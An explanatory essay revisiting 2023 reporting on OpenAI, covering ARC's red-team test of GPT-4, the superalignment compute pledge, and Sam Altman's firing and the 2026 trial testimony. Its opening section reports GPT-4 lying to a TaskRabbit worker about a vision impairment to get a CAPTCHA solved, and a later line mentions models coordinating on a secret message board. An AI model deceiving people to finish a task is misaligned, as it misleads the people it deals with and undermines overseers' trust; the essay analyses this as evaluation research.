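Andersen wrote that GPT-4 got stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs, and sent a screenshot of it to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not a robot and had a vision impairment. According to Andersen, it had also told the supervising researcher that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse.

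All of those words are in the transcript. What Andersen left out is how much a person did. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the testing team's own account, makes it possible to separate the steps:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Setting the task of hiring someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid CAPTCHA-solving service | ARC, in its instructions |
| Supplying a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 | ARC |
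| Writing the job description, offering $20 and choosing the worker | GPT-4 |
| Clicking, typing and taking screenshots | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| Thinking of asking the same worker to solve the CAPTCHA at login | A researcher, who replaced GPT-4's own idea |
| Deciding to hide that it was a robot, and inventing the impairment | GPT-4 |
| Ending the test | A researcher, after the second CAPTCHA expired |

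At login, GPT-4 had proposed giving the CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at solving it. The researcher wrote a new line of reasoning pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and GPT-4 continued from there. The worker solved the first CAPTCHA, then asked his question after the site presented a second. He solved the second too, but too late for GPT-4 to get into the account.

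In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk, Barnes gave a reasonable explanation for the human help. Her team had no good way for the model to browse the internet, so a person acted as the browser. The team expected proper browsing tools soon, and these had arrived by the time of the interview in June 2023. Testers also sometimes picked the most promising of several outputs, or corrected particular mistakes, to see whether a deeper problem remained. This makes sense as a way to find out what a slightly better model could do, but it makes the episode a poor guide to what GPT-4 could do unaided.

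Two details in the system card would have helped Andersen's readers. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 gave its reasoning "when prompted to reason out loud", but the profile makes it sound as if the model was confiding in its supervisor. OpenAI also warned that it had cherry-picked the examples in the card, so this transcript can't show how often GPT-4 would lie in that position.

GPT-4 did write the lie itself, though, and nobody told it to. ARC had nudged it a little by giving it a false name, and the excuse was close to the truth, because ARC had told it in its instructions that it could not process images. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told Andersen that such behaviour could be a precursor to models avoiding shutdown. That is a fair worry about later systems, but the transcript supports only the narrower claim that GPT-4 would deceive a stranger to finish a task it had been given.

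Andersen correctly reported the overall result, that GPT-4 did not copy itself or take control of anything. OpenAI called it "ineffective" at such tasks, but noted that ARC had tested only earlier versions and could not train them further.

### The sentence about pandemic viruses

To support Altman's fear of engineered pathogens, Andersen wrote that in June "an AI at MIT suggested four viruses that could ignite a pandemic". *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour finding out whether chatbots would help someone cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and offered further guidance. Andersen's wording makes it sound as if a laboratory's machine had acted on its own.

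Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make such agents accessible to people with little or no laboratory training as soon as scientists credibly identify them. An hour of questions can't establish that, because obtaining an agent takes more than information. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), published the same month, left open whether chatbots at the time taught such subjects any better than a search engine. OpenAI's own testers had found GPT-4's answers on unconventional weapons often too vague or inaccurate to use. The 2025 assessments that Matteo Wong described make Altman's fear look better founded now than it did then.

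### What happened to the promises and predictions

Andersen reported that OpenAI had pledged 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to Sutskever's alignment work, over four years. The company had announced the pledge that July, along with a new "superalignment" team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira criticized the plan that month in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, arguing for stopping altogether.

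The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and Goldman and Kahn (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was folding the team into its other research. Days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted sources who said the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had turned down the team's requests for chips.

In April 2026 The New Yorker put the actual figure at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI kept adding chips after making the pledge, so the two percentages may not be of the same total, and the exact shortfall is hard to work out. The refused requests are clearer evidence that OpenAI did not keep its word. Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor fit with much of traditional AI safety, but that the company would keep running safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent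 projects".

Altman's refusal to take OpenAI public did not last either. In 2023 he told Andersen that he would raise "whatever it takes" but would never go public, having once heard that a founder should not hand control to "cokeheads on Wall Street". In October 2025, when OpenAI replaced its capped returns with ordinary stock, Altman said that a public listing was the company's most likely path because it would need so much capital.

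He was right about GPT-4 itself, which he called more like a tool than a creature because it could not pursue a goal over long periods. Barnes's team, which later became the independent organisation METR, now measures this ability by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes about half the time. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 (Mar 2023)* puts GPT-4 at a little over five minutes and the best model it lists at more than 17 hours. Understanding AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 12 hours.

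The distinction between tool and agent was therefore accurate in 2023, but it didn't stay reassuring for long. Sutskever had told Andersen to imagine future AI as "an automated organization" whose parts cooperate like bees in a hive. In 2026, OpenAI models divided up work on a secret message board, a small and unwelcome version of what he had described.

Altman thought scientific discovery would be the "big one" that signaled AGI. GPT-4 could combine existing ideas, but he wanted an AI that could build on human knowledge and go beyond it, and he looked forward to telling one to "go figure out the rest of physics". He thought this would need something new on top of language models, and the reasoning models of 2024 supplied at least part of it.

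In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). OpenAI also released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts accepted that proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), but noted that the human work it rests on had not received proper credit. Altman had asked for new knowledge from a general reasoning system, and these proofs provide it in mathematics, though most of physics still depends on experiments.

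Andersen's judgement of Altman's character is harder to defend. He showed some skepticism, calling Altman's explanation of his remark about leaving Europe "perhaps a distinction without a difference". But the people he quoted at OpenAI worked for Altman, and reporters who later spoke to former employees and directors heard worse accounts of him. The Atlantic published a harsher account in May 2025, drawing on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, it describes Altman as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes" in 2023.

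Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz interviewed more than 100 people for The New Yorker, and Mother Jones reported that most of them described Altman as having an unrelenting drive for power. An OpenAI board member told Farrow and Marantz that Altman also had a strong desire to please people, which a visiting journalist could easily mistake for candour. Andersen's main conclusion still holds because it never depended on Altman being trustworthy. Sutskever, who still sounded like a close colleague in the profile, had lost confidence in Altman by the autumn.

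## November 2023: the report on Altman's firing, and what later evidence showed

### From the firing to Altman's return

On Friday 17 November 2023, at about noon in California, Ilya Sutskever asked Sam Altman to join a video call with the board. Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race. Sutskever read him a short statement dismissing him as chief executive. The board's public announcement, reprinted in *A tale of two camps* (Goudarzi, 2023), accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the firing only moments before it happened.

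Mira Murati became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman resigned within hours, as did three senior researchers. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares worth millions. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reported in The New Yorker that Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned.

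On Sunday, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati wanted to rehire both. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI group at Microsoft, which would also hire anyone who left OpenAI with them.

Employees could now threaten to leave without risking unemployment. Eventually, 745 of about 770 signed a letter saying they might quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Not everyone signed out of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on long-term safety, later testified that she signed because she thought everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she trusted even less on safety.

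Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats, while Adam D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

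### What the November report said

The Atlantic published Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" on the Sunday after Altman's firing, while the crisis was still unresolved, and updated it the next morning. Hao was already writing a book about the company. She and Warzel drew on interviews with ten current and former employees and called the firing "the culmination of a power struggle between the company's two ideological extremes".

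Hao explained the argument in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *The Saga at OpenAI*. Some people had joined OpenAI to build products, while others had joined because a nonprofit ran it and could stop the products if necessary. The division was older than ChatGPT (Altman had written to staff about "tribes" in 2019), but ChatGPT's success gave each side new evidence. The commercial camp saw enormous demand. The camp that feared existential risk saw 100 million people using a system in ways its makers had not expected, some of which were abusive. Altman and Brockman sided with the first camp and Sutskever with the second.

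Much of the report was about ordinary strain in a company that had grown too fast. The trust-and-safety staff, which deals with misuse, was already small, and managers moved some of its members off other kinds of abuse to work on one urgent problem. Some employees struggled with their mental health. Others learned of a colleague's firing only when the person disappeared from Slack, the company's messaging system.

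Many members of the alignment team thought OpenAI had released GPT-4 and built it into other products too quickly, after too little safety work. Only some of them feared extinction, though the number was growing. The team also worked on getting models to follow instructions and to stop producing toxic or false statements, so its concerns don't fit neatly into either of the report's two camps.

The report's most memorable details were about Sutskever. He led employees in chanting "Feel the AGI" at the company's 2022 holiday party. He also commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI for a leadership retreat and set it on fire. Business Insider retold the effigy story from the report. These stories reveal a lot about Sutskever and the mood around him, but they don't explain why a majority of the directors voted to fire Altman.

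Hao and Warzel ended by arguing that a handful of people were making decisions about AI for everyone else. Hao told Hendrix that three board members had been able to change the direction of the technology. The firing took four votes on a board of six, but that does little to weaken her argument. She also thought policymakers relied too heavily on AI companies for advice, and she saw the companies' influence in the existential-risk provisions of President Biden's executive order.

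### What it did not establish

Hao told Hendrix on 22 November that nobody outside the board knew why it had fired Altman. She didn't know whether Sutskever had started the effort to remove him or only delivered the message. Her sources could describe years of tension inside OpenAI, but the link between that tension and the board's vote was an inference.

Many readers took the report as an explanation of the firing. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) praised the reporting and thought it strongly supported the theory that a dispute over speed and safety had caused the firing. This explanation was also useful to people on Altman's side. One of his advisers, Chris Lehane, has insisted that the firing was a coup by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good and often worries about AI. Hendrix suspected that the story would also help OpenAI's marketing by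 making its products seem powerful and frightening. Emily Bender had said the same of the extinction warnings in June.

The Atlantic's Ross Andersen and Damon Beres also wrote about the crisis. Hao's article "Why Won't OpenAI Say What the Q* Algorithm Is?" covered a secret OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning that press reports had linked to the firing. Its subtitle was a complaint that such secrecy hinders scientific consensus. Toner did not include Q* among the main reasons she later gave for the board's decision.

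### Speed or honesty

The directors might have fired Altman because he was releasing products faster than they considered safe, or because they no longer believed what he told them. These are separate explanations, since a director could distrust Altman without objecting to any product he had released.

Early signs favored the second explanation. Shear, who had just taken the job and had no obvious reason to protect Altman, denied that a disagreement had caused the firing. In December 2023 The Washington Post reported that a few senior leaders had gone to the board that autumn and described Altman as psychologically abusive. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, concluded that Altman had also tried to force out a director he disliked by lying to some directors about what others had said.

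In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale completed the investigation that Altman had agreed to. OpenAI announced that his behaviour "did not mandate removal" and returned him to the board. In a summary of about 800 words, the company described a breakdown in trust and said that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the firing.

That summary is weak evidence that Altman was honest. People involved told Farrow and Marantz that WilmerHale never wrote a report and gave its findings to Summers and Taylor orally. One employee said the investigators were interested in the events of that November, not in Altman's longer record. Taylor called the review thorough and independent. The summary is better evidence of the board's motive, because Toner, who had little reason to help the new directors, also gave trust as the main issue.

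In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about ChatGPT's release and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She said he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Two executives had also brought the board screenshots and other documents that they said showed him lying and manipulating people.

Two books by journalists added more details in 2025. In "The Optimist", Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey found that senior employees at Loopt, Altman's first company, had twice asked its board to remove him. A Loopt director denied that these attempts were serious. Hagey's account of the OpenAI crisis, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises, describes accusations and shifting alliances.

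Hao returned to the subject in The Atlantic that May with "What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman", drawn from her book "Empire of AI". Her new article put much more weight on Altman's conduct. Fortune (2025) cited her reporting that Murati had told colleagues she was not comfortable with Altman leading OpenAI to AGI. Sutskever had similar doubts. Hao still covered the ideological side, describing a meeting in the summer of 2023 at which Sutskever said, apparently in earnest, that OpenAI would build a bunker before releasing AGI. According to Futurism's *Hunker Down*, he added that going into it would be optional.

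She also explained Sutskever's reversal. In a passage that Slashdot quotes, she writes that he began to waver when it looked as if OpenAI might fall apart, and that he pleaded with the other directors to reconsider. He gave the same reason in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, saying he thought the company "would be destroyed" if Altman did not return. His public regret is therefore poor evidence that he had changed his mind about Altman.

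### The memos and the alleged misstatements about safety

Farrow and Marantz published their investigation in April 2026. They had read the memos that Sutskever sent to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo in the autumn of 2023, with about seventy pages of messages and personnel documents. He sent them as disappearing messages, and some of the material was photographed with a phone, apparently to keep it off company devices. The memo on Altman opens with a list of his alleged habits, the first of which is "Lying".

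No single revelation in the memos is devastating, and many of the incidents would look minor on their own, such as offering two people the same job or giving contradictory accounts of who should appear on a live stream. Sutskever argued that they added up, and that such conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

In some incidents, honesty and safety were hard to separate. Altman told the board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved various features of the forthcoming GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. One let users fine-tune the model for particular tasks, and another deployed it as a personal assistant.

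As McCauley left that meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about a "breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it during hours of briefings. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the release, which it describes as GPT-4, among the board's red flags. Because Microsoft made the release, the complaint against Altman is mainly that he did not disclose it.

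Another case involved GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. According to Sutskever's memos, Altman told Murati in 2023 that it did not need safety approval, citing OpenAI's general counsel, Jason Kwon. Murati asked Kwon, who replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal". Murati later gave a similar account in sworn testimony, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

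Neither The New Yorker nor the former directors showed that any of this led to a serious accident. But the board depended on Altman for much of what it knew about safety. If he told directors that a review had taken place when it had not, they could not judge whether OpenAI was moving too fast.

### Testimony in 2026

Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning their charitable mission, went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. The former directors and executives had to answer questions under oath about the firing.

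Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause". She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. McCauley spoke more directly about safety, testifying that people had increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the company, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

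Sutskever's testimony casts doubt on the November report's timeline. He confirmed that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). If "at least a year" is accurate, he started before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so ChatGPT's success did not cause his doubts, though it may have made them more urgent.

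Murati doesn't fit the two-camp account either. She supplied material for Sutskever's memos, but when the head of the alignment effort complained about missing computing power, she told him to stop pressing because the 20% promise had never been realistic. D'Angelo, who voted against Altman, ran a technology company. Many people who worried about safety signed the letter to bring Altman back.

Some of these witnesses had reasons to be hostile. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats, and Murati and Sutskever had started rival companies. But Sutskever held one of the largest known individual stakes in OpenAI, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, so he could have lost a lot of money by damaging the company. More importantly, the memos date from 2023, before there was a lawsuit to influence.

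Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy business person". He blamed misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He had told The New Yorker that he used to be too inclined to avoid conflict. The Decoder also quoted him as saying that some people want a leader who never changes his mind. Avoiding conflict and changing his mind might explain some broken promises, but they don't explain telling directors that a panel had approved something it had not. An honest mistake could explain that.

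On 18 May the trial's advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether Altman had misled the board.

The evidence suggests that the immediate cause of the firing was the board's loss of trust in Altman. Safety concerns help explain why the directors thought this justified firing a successful chief executive. Hao and Warzel were right that OpenAI was divided over how fast to move, but they overstated that division's part in the board's decision.

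### What became of the nonprofit's control

The nonprofit's directors had used their most important power, firing the chief executive, and employees and investors had forced them to reverse the decision within five days. OpenAI then planned to make its commercial arm independent of the nonprofit. In April 2025, twelve former employees told the court in Musk's case that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots. OpenAI dropped the plan on 5 May and said the nonprofit would stay in control.

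The restructuring that October formally kept that promise by leaving the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. But by late 2026 its stake had fallen from 26% to about 22.5%, which would be worth more than $190 billion at the $852 billion valuation KTVU gave in May.

But the foundation gave up its claim on all profit above the investors' caps, a claim that might have been worth more. If OpenAI becomes as profitable as its founders hoped, the foundation will now get its percentage and other shareholders will get the rest.

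The foundation's independence is also doubtful. Farrow and Marantz reported that all but one of its directors also sit on the company's board. One board governed both organisations before 2023 too, but the mission then came before investors' returns. Now the company only has to weigh the mission against those returns.

Musk had asked the court to turn OpenAI back into a nonprofit, so the dismissal of his claims left the new structure in place. The foundation's directors still control the company and can replace its chief executive. They would again need employees and investors to accept the decision, and employees and investors other than Microsoft now own more than half of the company.
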